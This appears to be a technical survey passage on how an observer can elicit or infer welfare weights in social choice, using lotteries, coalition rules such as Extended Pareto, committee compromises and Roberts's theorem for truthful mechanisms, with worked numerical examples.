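*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) uses a similar search to find out how someone trades off the different errors a classifier can make. The number of questions needed to narrow the range to a width of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), and no other method using pairwise comparisons can improve on that rate. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a live version in which people choose between combinations of false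 positives and false negatives. The program stops once the range is 0.05 or narrower. It needs up to three questions a round because it looks for the best point on a curve. The search for the indifference point needs only one question a round and reaches the same width after five questions.

Capozza and Srinivasan planned an experiment that applies the idea to money. A participant sees two recipients with different incomes, each of whom has received $1,000, and decides whether to take money from the richer one and give money to the poorer one. The aim is to find the amounts at which the participant is indifferent. If a participant is indifferent about taking $250 from the richer person to give the poorer one $100, a dollar to the richer person has 100/250, or 0.4, of the weight of a dollar to the poorer one. As before, the richer person's weight divided by the poorer person's equals the poorer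 person's gain divided by the richer person's loss, but here the weights are per dollar rather than on 0–1 utility. *Who Should Get Money?* (2024) presents the method as a way to elicit welfare weights from samples of the general population.

### Mistaken answers

People are most likely to answer inconsistently when two options are almost equally good, and bisection leads to such options. Suppose the planner with a ratio of 3 answers unreliably whenever the chance of a₁ is between 0.32 and 0.35. According to the 2018 study of classifiers, a binary search heads back in the right direction once it leaves such a region, so the damage is limited. But further questions cannot narrow the result beyond that region, which here corresponds to ratios between about 2.86 and 3.13.

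In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) allow for such errors by loosening every inequality by a margin δ. A person who prefers one option may then actually value it up to δ less than the other. Suppose the observer fixes w₂ at 1 and δ at 0.1. The earlier preference for a₂ over a 40% chance of a₁ now implies only that 0.4w₁ is at most 1.1, and the preference for a 60% chance of a₁ over a₂ implies only that 0.6w₁ is at least 0.9. The range for w₁/w₂ widens from 1.67–2.5 to 1.5–2.75.

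A margin doesn't protect against a careless answer to an easy question, which permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the range. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes an approach by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows a limited number of earlier answers to be wrong. The remaining range is wider under this approach because the observer can rule out fewer weights.

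### More than two people

For n people, the observer needs n − 1 ratios. The simplest method is to compare everyone with the same reference person, because errors multiply along a chain of comparisons. If w₁/w₂ is between 1.67 and 2.5 and w₂/w₃ is between 0.8 and 1.25, then w₁/w₃ is between about 1.33 and 3.13.

The observer can save questions by considering all the weights at once, rather than one ratio at a time, and choosing each question to cut through the middle of the region of weights that still fit the answers. Zilberstein and colleagues use such a method in the first phase of their procedure, then switch to one that is slower but certain to converge. They show that the number of questions any method needs is at least proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε the permitted error. Their study of heart transplant policy took about 40 questions per participant.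 The weights in that study apply to objectives, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and greater equity, but the mathematics is the same for people.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) finds that choosing questions in light of earlier answers greatly reduces the number needed, but an observer who has only a record of past decisions cannot choose the questions. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues study this case in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), with public health officials' choices during the Covid-19 pandemic as a motivating example. The rules they consider include weighted sums, weighted products and concern only for the worst-off. If the observer knows everyone's utilities but not the weights, the number of decisions sufficient to learn the rule grows roughly in proportion to d log d for d people, so it is about 20 times as large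 for 100 people as for 10.

Pardeshi and colleagues measure success by how well the learned rule predicts the planner's choices. A rule can predict nearly all of these choices correctly and still give a very inaccurate weight to someone whom few of them affected.

### When the ratio cannot be found

Independent prospects requires more alternatives than people. With too few alternatives, no amount of data can reveal every ratio. Suppose the planner in the three-person example loses a₀ and can choose only among a₁, a₂, a₃ and lotteries over them. The three people's expected utilities then always add up to 1, so if person 3 is indifferent between two different lotteries, person 1's gain must equal person 2's loss. Because the planner gives person 1 more weight, the planner is never indifferent between two such lotteries, and the observer can't find a rate between persons 1 and 2. Adding the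 same number to every weight adds the same amount to the value of every lottery, so weights of 2, 1 and 1 give the same ranking as 3, 2 and 2 or 11, 10 and 10. The observer learns that w₁ is greater than w₂, but the ratio could be any number above 1. The observer can still find the rate between persons 2 and 3, which is 1, because the planner is indifferent between a₂ and a₃.

With two people and only two alternatives, the council's preferences may also fail to determine the ratio of the weights. If the library can go only to North or South, lotteries differ only in the chance they give North. Ann prefers a higher chance and Bob a lower one. If the council is indifferent between the sites, Ann and Bob have equal weights. If it prefers North, it always prefers a higher chance of North, as Ann does. Her weight is then greater than Bob's, but it might be 1.1 times as large or 1,000 times as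 large.

Adding Centre solves the problem. Ann's and Bob's utilities for Centre are 0.7 and 0.6, as before. Suppose the council is indifferent between Centre and a lottery with an 85% chance of North and a 15% chance of South. The lottery gives Ann an expected utility of 0.85 and Bob 0.15, so compared with Centre, she gains 0.15 and he loses 0.45. The rate between Ann and Bob is 0.15/0.45, or one third, so Ann's weight is three times Bob's.

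When the independent prospects condition fails, Coulhon and Mongin consider dropping people from the sum until the rest satisfy it, which makes the remaining weights unique. But those weights depend on whom the observer drops. In Fleurbaey and Mongin's counterexample, where person 3's utility is always twice the sum of the other two people's, the weights 1, 1 and ½ give the same social ranking as 2, 2 and 0, and as 0, 0 and 1. Coulhon and Mongin concede that their solution is only partial, and consider it "slippery" to argue that the choice of whom to drop doesn't matter. Börgers and Choo draw no conclusion about two people's relative weight when the planner's choices reveal no rate between them.

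If two people have identical preferences, no pair of lotteries can set one's gain against the other's loss. Suppose person 3 comes to have exactly the same preferences as person 2, and the planner keeps weights of 2, 1 and 1 for persons 1, 2 and 3. The planner is then indifferent between a₁ and a₂, so the observer can infer that persons 2 and 3 together have as much weight as person 1, but not whether they have 1 each or 1.9 and 0.1. If two people's preferences are nearly identical, a suitable pair may exist, but the gain and the loss will both be tiny, so a small error in measuring either person's utility can change the ratio greatly.

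## Adding weights over disjoint groups

Most decisions affect groups, such as the tenants of a street, so an observer may want to know how much a whole group counts. A coalition is any set of people, and its coalition weight is the sum of its members' welfare weights. In the three-person example, persons 2 and 3 each have a weight of 1, so the coalition {2, 3} has a weight of 2, which is the social value of raising each member's utility by one unit.

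The observer can also measure a coalition's weight directly. A coin flip between a₂ and a₃ gives persons 2 and 3 an expected utility of 0.5 each, and a coin flip between a₁ and a₀ gives person 1 an expected utility of 0.5. Both coin flips have a social value of 1, so the planner is indifferent. A gain of 0.5 to each of persons 2 and 3 therefore balances a gain of 0.5 to person 1, and w({2, 3}) = w₁ = 2. Testing persons 2 and 3 separately gives each a weight of 1, and these weights also sum to 2.

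The sum of the members' weights can differ from the weight found by testing the group directly if the planner is not a weighted utilitarian. Nascimento (2011), in *Zhou's aggregation theorems with multiple welfare weights*, considers planners who like to randomize. Such a planner has several lists of weights and values each option at the lowest total that any list gives it. Suppose the lists are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 2, 0.5, 1.5. Then a₁ is worth 2, a₂ and a₃ are worth 0.5 each, and a coin flip between a₂ and a₃ is worth 1. An observer who tests persons 2 and 3 separately finds weights of 0.5 each, which add up to 1, but testing them as a group gives 2. The sum is lower because this planner values giving both people a chance.

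### Groups whose members gain different amounts

If a coalition's members gain different amounts, the observer can multiply the coalition weight by the members' average utility, weighted by their welfare weights. For a coalition A, this average is

u_A = (sum of wᵢuᵢ over the members of A) / w(A).

The lottery L gives persons 1 and 2 expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Their weighted average is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/3, or about 0.417. Multiplying by the coalition weight of 3 gives 1.25, which is the social value of L because person 3 gets nothing. In the social sum, the coalition {1, 2} counts as a single person with utility u_A and a weight of 3.

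Coalition weights add up only if the coalition's utility keeps its members' units, so the observer must not stretch it to run from 0 to 1, as is done for a person's utility. Suppose the council gives Ann and Bob a weight of 1 each. Their average utility is 0.5 for North, 0.65 for Centre and 0.5 for South, a range of only 0.15. Stretching that range to 1 would reduce the coalition's weight from 2 to 0.3. If Bob had exactly Ann's preferences, the average would already run from 0 to 1 and the weight would stay at 2.

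### The Extended Pareto rule

A planner may also judge which outcomes would be better if only some of the people counted, as a council does when it settles a matter that concerns one district. Here, a coalition "prefers" p to q if the planner ranks p above q on its behalf. For a coalition of one, this ranking is the person's own preference.

Under the Extended Pareto rule, if two disjoint coalitions both weakly prefer p to q, then so does their union, and the union's preference is strict if either coalition's is. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, trace the rule to a 1974 text by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, made it an axiom for social welfare functions. The rule implies the ordinary Pareto condition, because we can build up the whole society one person at a time.

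The rule is more demanding than the Pareto condition because it restricts how a planner may treat the same person in different groups. Suppose person 1 is the poorest of the three and person 3 the richest, and a planner gives double weight to the poorest member of each group. The weights are 2, 1 and 1 for the whole society, but 2 and 1 for persons 2 and 3 on their own. Person 1 is indifferent between a 70% chance of a₂, with a₀ otherwise, and a₃ for certain. The coalition {2, 3} prefers the lottery, by 1.4 to 1, but the whole society prefers a₃, by 1 to 0.7. This combination of preferences violates the Extended Pareto rule.

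The planner could defend this policy by saying that poverty is relative to the group. Someone who finds that convincing has a reason to reject the rule. But a planner can help the poor without violating the rule, by giving people higher weights for having low incomes, as long as each person's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group.

The observer can sometimes infer a coalition's preferences from the overall social ranking. If person 1 is indifferent between p and q, then under the rule the whole society must rank them as the coalition {2, 3} does. Given independent prospects, enough such comparisons exist to reveal the coalition's entire ranking. Without independent prospects, the observer may need separate judgements about smaller groups.

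### Why a union's utility is a weighted average

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, assume that every coalition's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and that, for at least one pair of lotteries, everyone strictly prefers the same one. In the three-person example, everyone prefers an equal chance of a₁, a₂ and a₃ to a₀. They set everyone's utility at 0 for the worse lottery and 1 for the better one. By the Extended Pareto rule, every coalition also prefers the better lottery, so they can put its utility on the same scale.

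Now take two disjoint coalitions A and B.

1. The Extended Pareto rule for A and B is simply the Pareto condition, with two coalitions in place of two people.
2. By Harsanyi's theorem, the union's utility is therefore a times u_A plus b times u_B plus a constant, where a and b are positive.
3. All three utilities are 0 at the worse lottery, so the constant is 0. All three are 1 at the better lottery, so a + b = 1.

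The union's utility is therefore λu_A + (1 − λ)u_B, for some λ strictly between 0 and 1. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also prove the converse, that the planner satisfies the Extended Pareto rule if every union's utility is an average of this kind.

Here, each person's utility is measured in units of the improvement that everyone wants, so the weights can differ from those on the 0–1 scale. In the three-person example, the improvement raises each person's 0–1 utility by one third, so the weights are still 2, 1 and 1.

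### Why a person's weight is the same in every coalition

The averaging formula allows a different λ for every pair of coalitions, so a further proof is needed that each person has a single weight. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove it with geometry. They treat a coalition's utilities for the alternatives as the coordinates of a point. The point for a union then lies on the straight line between the points for its two parts. The proof requires at least three people whose points form a triangle, a condition they call richness.

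1. **Define the weights from pairs.** Choose a reference person and set that person's weight at 1. If the pair consisting of the reference person and person j has utility λu₁ + (1 − λ)uⱼ, then j's weight is (1 − λ)/λ. If j has exactly the same utility as the reference person, the pair reveals nothing, so compare j with someone else whose weight is already known.
2. **Carry a pair's ratio over to a trio.** Take three people x, y and z whose points form a triangle. The trio's utility is an average of the utilities of {x, y} and z. Adding z shrinks the shares of x and y in the same proportion, so the ratio between them is the same as in the pair. It also doesn't depend on who z is.
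3. **Check that the weights fit every such trio.** By step 2, the ratio between persons j and k is the same in every trio that forms a triangle. In a trio with the reference person, it is the ratio of the weights from step 1. If the reference person is on the same line as j and k, compare each of them with a third person who is not.
4. **Add people one at a time.** Suppose the weights work for all coalitions of up to k people, and consider a coalition of k + 1 whose points are not all on one line. Splitting off person x puts the coalition's point on the line between x's point and the point for the others. Splitting off someone else gives another line. If we choose the two people so that the lines differ, the lines cross at one point. The weighted average of all k + 1 people is on both lines, so it must be the coalition's point.
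5. **Deal with people whose points are on one line.** Add an outsider who is off the line, and find the enlarged coalition's point as in step 4. The line from the outsider's point through this one crosses the members' line at the original coalition's point.

Suppose the observer knows only that the planner weights persons 1 and 2 in the ratio 2:1, and persons 1 and 3 in the same ratio. The point for all three people must be on the line from (2u₁ + u₂)/3 to u₃ and on the line from (2u₁ + u₃)/3 to u₂. These lines meet only at (2u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/4, so the weights are 2, 1 and 1.

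The proof also shows why coalition weights add. When coalitions A and B combine, A's share λ is w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)). In the example, {1, 2} has a share of three quarters and person 3 has one quarter. An observer who treats {1, 2} as a single unit therefore finds that it has three times person 3's weight, which matches the sum of its members' weights, 2 + 1.

### When everyone's utilities lie on a line

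Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi give an example in which the planner satisfies the Extended Pareto rule but has no consistent weights. The example can be illustrated with three residents, x, y and z, who all like a large park best and no park least. A small park has a utility of 0 for x, 0.5 for y and 1 for z. The planner values the small park for each group as follows.

| Group | Planner's utility for the small park | Ratio of weights |
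|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | 1/4 | w(x)/w(y) = 1 |
| {y, z} | 3/4 | w(y)/w(z) = 1 |
| {x, z} | 3/8 | w(x)/w(z) = 5/3 |
| {x, y, z} | 7/16 | – |

The first two rows imply that x and z have equal weights, but the third implies that x's weight is 5/3 times z's. The planner still satisfies the Extended Pareto rule, because every union's value lies strictly between the values for its parts. For example, the value for {x, y, z} is 7/16, which is between 1/4 for {x, y} and 1 for z.

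The proof fails here because the residents differ only in how they value the small park. Their points all lie on one line, so the lines in step 4 coincide instead of meeting at a single point. A planner with judgements like these has no fixed weights, and checking the Extended Pareto rule alone does not reveal the problem.

Richness is easier to satisfy than independent prospects once there are more than three people. Suppose a council can build a library, a park, both or neither. Four residents all like building both best and building neither least, and they have the following utilities for the library alone and the park alone.

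| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Park only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Independent prospects fails because there are as many people as alternatives. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the library and the park an average utility of 0.5 each, and so do weights of 3, 1, 3 and 1. Even the council's complete ranking for all four residents is the same under both lists. But the residents' points form a square, so richness holds, and the council's judgements about smaller groups distinguish the two lists. For residents 1 and 2 alone, the library has an average utility of 0.5 with equal weights and 0.35 with weights of 3 and 1.

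### When one group silences another

A weaker version of the Extended Pareto rule drops the requirement about strict preferences. If one coalition strictly prefers p and the other is indifferent, their union may be indifferent. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show that this allows a planner to rank people as well as weight them. A coalition's utility is then the weighted average of its highest-ranked members' utilities, and the other members' utilities don't count.

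Suppose a council ranks three residents, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, above three visitors, with weights of 1 each. The council counts visitors' preferences only in coalitions that contain no residents. If a coalition includes residents and they are all indifferent between two options, the council is indifferent too, even if every visitor prefers the same option.

No number describes how much a resident counts relative to a visitor. Multiplying all the visitors' weights by 1,000 would not change any of the council's judgements. An observer who saw only the ranking for all six people would give the visitors weights of zero, and would miss that the council weights them equally among themselves. The theorem requires each person to have at least two others of the same rank whose points form a triangle with that person's.

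Ranking people in this way requires a sharp boundary between them. Suppose the possible members of a coalition range from full-time residents to one-day visitors, with every degree in between. If residents outrank visitors, some cutoff must separate them, and replacing someone just above it with an almost identical person just below it can abruptly change what the coalition prefers. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that if such small replacements never cause an abrupt change, everyone has the same rank and a positive weight.

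### How many pairs are enough

Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, prove that judgements about n − 1 pairs determine the weights of n people if the pairs form a spanning tree, which is a network that connects everyone and contains no loops. For ten people, an observer needs judgements about only nine pairs, out of 1,023 possible coalitions. Besides the Extended Pareto rule, the result requires that the planner can compare any two lotteries on behalf of each pair, and that no three people's utilities are linearly dependent. The planner need not be able to make every comparison for larger groups, because the pairs already determine those rankings.

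Multiplying ratios along the tree gives the weights. If w₁/w₂ is 2 and w₂/w₃ is 3, then w₁/w₃ must be 6, and the weights are 6, 3 and 1. Baucells and Shapley compare this to the absence of arbitrage in currency markets. If a trader could change dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars at a profit, the exchange rates would be inconsistent. Likewise, the ratios around any loop of people must multiply to 1, as they do here (2 × 3 × 1/6 = 1).

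Suppose the planner instead weights persons 1 and 3 at 4:1 when considering only the two of them. Take a change that raises person 1's utility by 0.1, lowers person 3's by 0.5 and leaves person 2 indifferent. The pair {1, 3} opposes the change, since 4 × 0.1 is less than 0.5. But the whole group, with weights of 6, 3 and 1, supports it, since 6 × 0.1 is more than 0.5, so the planner has violated the Extended Pareto rule.

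The pairs must connect everyone. For four people, judgements about {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} leave person 4's weight unknown, although three pairs would be enough if they connected everyone. The observer can use any remaining pairs to check the weights. Ten people form 45 pairs, so 36 remain after nine are used to find the weights.

### Joining overlapping groups

Baucells and Samet show that an observer can combine the weights from overlapping groups if the independent prospects condition holds. Suppose the planner weights persons 1 and 2 at 2:1, and persons 2, 3 and 4 at 3:1:2. Person 2 belongs to both groups, so the observer multiplies the first ratio by 3 to give person 2 the same number in both. The first ratio becomes 6:3, and the combined weights for persons 1 to 4 are 6:3:1:2.

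The method works for any number of groups, provided that overlaps link them all. In an example by Baucells and Samet, the groups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} determine the weights of all seven people. The first two groups share persons 2 and 3, which provides a check because the ratio of those two people's weights must be the same in both groups.

The independent prospects condition is essential when some groups have more than two members. Baucells and Samet give a counterexample with four people in which the utilities of any three are independent but those of all four are not. The planner has a complete ranking for {1, 2} and another for {2, 3, 4}, but cannot rank every pair of lotteries for all four people.

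The four residents who want a library or a park provide a numerical example of the same kind. Suppose the council weights residents 1 and 2 equally, and also residents 2, 3 and 4. Combining the groups gives everyone a weight of 1, so the library should have a utility of 0.5 for the whole group, as should the park. But the Extended Pareto rule also allows the council to value both at 0.55:

- Weights of 3, 7, 7 and 7 give both options a utility of 0.55 and treat residents 2, 3 and 4 equally.
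- Weights of 5, 5, 9 and 5 also give both options a utility of 0.55 and treat residents 1 and 2 equally.

These lists represent the same ranking because the four utilities are dependent. The Extended Pareto rule therefore holds for both groups, although no single list with a utility of 0.55 treats both groups equally. The council could even leave open whether the library is better than a 52% chance of building both and a 48% chance of building neither.

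This freedom depends on the council having no complete ranking for residents 3 and 4. If it had one, it would have to weight them equally to be consistent with its judgements about {2, 3, 4}, and the library's utility for the whole group would be 0.5. For an observer with dependent utilities, judgements about pairs are therefore safer than judgements about larger groups.

### Agreements between members of a committee

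The observer can also recover weights when there is no single planner and people compromise with one another. In *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, Baucells and Sarin (2002) propose a procedure in which committee members meet in pairs and each pair agrees on a single number. In one of their examples, two people have the following utilities for money.

| | $0 | $200 | $500 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
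| Person 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |

They agree that their utility as a pair for $500 should be 0.55. This compromise is 0.05 from person 1's utility and 0.20 from person 2's, so person 1 has four times person 2's weight (0.8 versus 0.2). The pair's utility for $200 must then be 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24.

If they agree on a utility of 0.32 for $200 instead, they violate the Pareto condition. Lottery A gives a 60% chance of $500, and lottery B gives a 75% chance of $200 and a 12% chance of $1,000. Both give nothing otherwise. Person 1 prefers A, by an expected utility of 0.30 to 0.27, and so does person 2, by 0.45 to 0.42. But as a pair they would prefer B, by 0.36 to 0.33.

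Committee members can also compromise on how much a criterion matters. Baucells and Sarin describe four people who judge proposals by three criteria. They agree on how well each proposal meets each criterion but disagree on how important the criteria are. Each person expresses the criteria's importance as shares that add up to 1. Three compromises are enough to find all four people's weights.

| Pair | Criterion | Importance to each | Compromise | Ratio of weights |
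|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.22 | w₂/w₁ = 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | First | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.12 | w₃/w₁ = 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | Third | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.25 | w₄/w₃ = 3 |

The four people's weights are 1, 1.5, 0.25 and 0.75, a ratio of 4:6:1:3. Averaging their shares with these weights gives the three criteria an importance of about 0.21, 0.41 and 0.37 for the committee, without anyone having to negotiate about the second criterion.

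In a large organization, representatives of departments can negotiate instead. Baucells and Sarin show that the rate at which two coalitions trade off their average utilities is the ratio of their summed weights. Suppose one department weights its two members at 2:1, another weights its two at 3:1, and their representatives agree on weights of 3 and 2 for the departments. Dividing each department's weight in its members' ratio gives weights of 2 and 1 in the first department, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the second.

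As with an observer's own tests, the ratio is unreliable when two people's preferences are nearly identical. In another of Baucells and Sarin's examples, two people's utilities for a sum of money are about 0.52 and 0.46, and they compromise on 0.51. The first person's weight on this scale is about 4.3 times the second's if calculated from the unrounded utilities, but 5 times if calculated from the rounded ones. Pairs should therefore compromise on something they clearly disagree about.

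Baucells and Sarin advise against relying on the minimum number of agreements. They recommend showing each pair what their compromise implies for other outcomes and for the final ranking, so that the pair can revise it if one of them has unknowingly given up too much. They leave open whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the weights in practice. Even a consistent set of agreements may reflect who bargains better rather than what anyone considers fair, so the weights measure how much influence each person has in the committee's decisions, not how much the members think each person deserves.

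### Infinite populations

With infinitely many people, an observer may be able to assign weights to groups but not to individuals. Zhou (1997), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems*, extends Harsanyi's theorem to such populations. If the planner satisfies the Pareto condition, social utility is still a linear function of individual utilities, and nobody's gain counts as a loss. Under some regularity conditions, the weighted sum becomes an integral:

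W(a) = ∫ uᵢ(a) dμ(i).

Here μ is a measure, which assigns a weight to each group so that the weights of disjoint groups add up. Suppose residents occupy every point along a road one kilometre long, and a group's weight is the length of road it occupies, in kilometres. The residents between 0.2 and 0.5 kilometres have a weight of 0.3, and those between 0.5 and 0.6 kilometres have a weight of 0.1, so together they have a weight of 0.4. Each resident has a weight of zero, so the planner ignores a benefit to one resident alone and violates the strict part of the Pareto condition.

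Some linear rules have no such integral. Suppose a planner compares outcomes for infinitely many successive generations by their long-run average utility, wherever that average exists. Raising every generation's utility by one unit raises the average by one, but raising it for only finitely many generations has no effect on the average. Each generation therefore has a weight of zero, and these weights add up to zero rather than the total weight of 1. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness*, show that social preferences remain a linear function of individual utilities even if people and planners cannot compare every two options, or give some considerations absolute priority over others. A utility may then have to be a list of numbers rather than a single number.

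## Recovering weights when only the chosen outcome is seen

A social choice function assigns only a chosen outcome to each profile, so the observer doesn't see how the planner ranks the other outcomes and can't look for two lotteries that the planner finds equally good. But the observer can change people's utilities and see when the chosen outcome changes.

Suppose a council will build a library, a park or a pool. Three residents report what each project is worth to them, in thousands of dollars. A formula multiplies the reports of residents 1, 2 and 3 by weights of 2, 1 and 1, adds the results for each project and selects the project with the highest total. An observer doesn't know the formula but can enter any reports and see which project wins. The weights apply to utility measured in money.

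### The threshold method

A person's stake in a choice between two projects is the difference in their worth to that person. To compare persons 1 and 2, the observer sets the values for the pool so low that it cannot win, and makes person 3 indifferent between the library and the park. Person 1 prefers the library by a fixed stake of 3. The observer then raises person 2's stake in favor of the park until the park wins instead of the library.

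The chosen outcome changes at a stake of 6, where the weighted stakes are equal. So 3w₁ = 6w₂, and w₁/w₂ = 6/3 = 2.

The method also works for groups. Suppose each member of coalition A has a stake of s in the library, each member of B has a stake of t in the park, and everyone else is indifferent. The winner changes when w(A) × s = w(B) × t, so the ratio w(A)/w(B) equals t/s at that point.

| Supporters of the library | Supporters of the park | Stake of each park supporter at the switch | Ratio of weights |
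|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, with a stake of 3 | Person 2 | 6 | w₁/w₂ = 2 |
| Person 1, with a stake of 3 | Persons 2 and 3 | 3 | w₁/w({2, 3}) = 1 |
| Persons 1 and 2, with a stake of 3 each | Person 3 | 9 | w({1, 2})/w₃ = 3 |

Bisection finds each switch quickly, as it does with lotteries.

### Removing a bonus for one outcome

A formula may also add a fixed bonus to one outcome, perhaps because the council already owns a site for the library. If the bonus is 1, person 2 now needs a stake of 7 in the park to offset person 1's stake of 3 in the library. An observer who divided 7 by 3 would put the ratio of person 1's weight to person 2's at 2.33, which is too high.

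A second threshold solves the problem. When person 1's stake is 4, the winner changes at a stake of 9 for person 2. Raising person 1's stake by 1 has raised the threshold by 2, so w₁/w₂ is 2. The bonus cancels because it is the same in both tests. In general, the threshold for person 2 is

t = (w₁/w₂)s + (C_library − C_park)/w₂,

where s is person 1's stake and the Cs are the bonuses. The ratio of the weights is the slope of this line. The rest of the threshold, 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, is the library's bonus divided by person 2's weight. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, derive the switching point in this form for any number of people and outcomes.

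The same correction works for groups. If persons 2 and 3 together oppose person 1, the winner changes at 3.5 each and then at 4.5 each. The slope is 1, so the combined weight of persons 2 and 3 equals person 1's.

A bonus can also mean that the observer has left someone out. A fourth resident with a weight of 1 and a constant stake of 1 in the library would produce the same thresholds. The ratio calculated from two thresholds is still correct if the missing person's stake doesn't change between the tests.

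### Payments that make people report truthfully

The threshold method recovers weights on reported values. If person 2 doubles every report, the formula in effect gives person 2's true values a weight of 2. To interpret the weights, the observer therefore needs to know whether people have a reason to exaggerate.

A rule is truthful if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists often achieve this with payments. Under the weighted Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, anyone whose report changes the outcome pays the smallest stake that would have changed it. Suppose person 1 has a stake of 5 in the library, and persons 2 and 3 have stakes of 4 and 2 in the park. With no bonus, the library wins by 10 to 6. Person 1 would have won with any stake above 3, and so pays 3. Persons 2 and 3 pay nothing.

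Person 1's payment depends only on the others' reports, so person 1 cannot reduce it by reporting a different stake. By reporting less than 3, person 1 would lose a library worth more to them than its price. If person 1's true stake were only 2, exaggerating would mean paying 3 for something worth 2.

An observer who sees the payments can also recover the weights, without searching for a switch. If person 2's stake rises from 4 to 5, person 1's payment rises from 3 to 3.5, and the increase of 0.5 is the ratio w₂/w₁. In Ma and colleagues' general formula, a person's payment is the weighted loss to everyone else divided by the person's own weight, so someone with twice the weight pays half as much to override the same opposition.

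### Roberts's theorem

The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, under certain conditions, every truthful rule has fixed weights. The conditions are as follows:

- Each person's utility is the value of the outcome to that person minus the payment.
- Valuations are unrestricted, which means that each person may attach any number, positive or negative, to each outcome.
- The rule does not use chance, and there are at least three outcomes, each of which wins for some reports.

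Such a rule always selects an outcome a with the highest value of

w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) + C_a,

where vᵢ(a) is the value of a to person i. The weights are not negative, and at least one is positive. Economists call a rule of this form an affine maximizer. Conversely, weighted VCG payments make any affine maximizer truthful if it breaks ties without regard to people's reports.

Roberts's theorem derives the weighted sum from people's incentives, so unlike Harsanyi's, it needs neither lotteries nor a social ranking. It allows weights of zero, so one person may have all the weight. The thresholds of any rule that meets the theorem's conditions lie on a straight line, and an observer can find its slope from two of them.

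The theorem fails when there are only two outcomes, as Marchant and Mishra note in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*. Suppose the council can build only the library or the park, and it builds the library if person 1's stake in it is greater than the cube of person 2's stake in the park. If the person whose project is built pays the smallest stake that would have won, neither person can gain by lying. But when person 2's stake is 1, 2 or 3, person 1 needs a stake of more than 1, 8 or 27, so there is no fixed ratio of weights.

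A third outcome shows that this rule is inconsistent. Suppose the council adds the pool and compares every pair of projects in the same way. Person 1 prefers the library to the park by 2 and the park to the pool by 2. Person 2 has the opposite preferences, each by 1. The library beats the park and the park beats the pool, because 2 is greater than 1³. But between the library and the pool, person 1's stake is 4 and person 2's is 2. The pool beats the library because 2³ is 8, which is greater than 4, so no project beats both of the others.

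### Where the weights appear in the proof

Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, call Roberts's proof somewhat "magical". Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan (2009) give simpler proofs in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*. Their first proof studies lists of each person's stake, which is how much more that person values one outcome than another. For example, someone who prefers the park to the library has a negative stake in the library against the park.

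1. **Changing one report.** A person's payment for a given outcome cannot depend on that person's own report, or the person would choose the report with the lowest payment. It follows that if a new report changes the winner from the library to the park, the person's reported value for the park must have risen by at least as much as the value for the library.
2. **Changing everyone's reports.** Suppose the library wins, and everyone's value for it then rises by more than their value for any other project. Changing the reports one person at a time shows that the library must still win.
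3. **Drawing a boundary.** Collect all the lists of stakes at which the library can win against the park. By step 2, raising everyone's stake in the library never takes a list out of this set. For any list outside the set, the park can win instead, so a boundary separates the two regions.
4. **Linking the boundaries.** If one list lets the library win against the park and another lets the park win against the pool, the sum of the two lists lets the library win against the pool, apart from borderline cases.
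5. **Removing the bonuses.** Find the equal stake for everyone at which two projects tie, and shift the boundary by that amount. With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a bonus of 1 for the library, the library and the park tie when everyone values the library at 0.25 less, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. After these shifts, every pair of projects has the same boundary, and it passes through the list of zeros.
6. **Showing that the boundary is flat.** Adding two lists inside the set gives another inside it, by step 4. Halving a list cannot take it out of the set. If it did, the negative of the half would be inside, and adding that negative twice to the original list would put the list of zeros strictly inside the set instead of on the boundary. The set is therefore convex, and so is the region on the other side, which is its mirror image. A boundary between two convex regions must be flat.

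The weights are the coefficients in the equation of this flat boundary, which consists of all the lists for which w₁ times person 1's stake, plus w₂ times person 2's, and so on, equals zero. In the council example, the observer used the threshold method to find the switches at (3, −6, 0) and (3, −3, −3). Both lists are on the boundary, since 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 and 2 × 3 − 3 − 3 = 0.

### When valuations are restricted

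The proof repeatedly relies on the existence of profiles with particular stakes. In step 4, for example, it must be possible for one person's stake to be as large as the sum of two others. According to Ma and colleagues, the theorem requires that people's stakes, rather than the values themselves, can take any size. If valuations are restricted, the necessary profiles may not exist, and truthful rules without fixed weights become possible.

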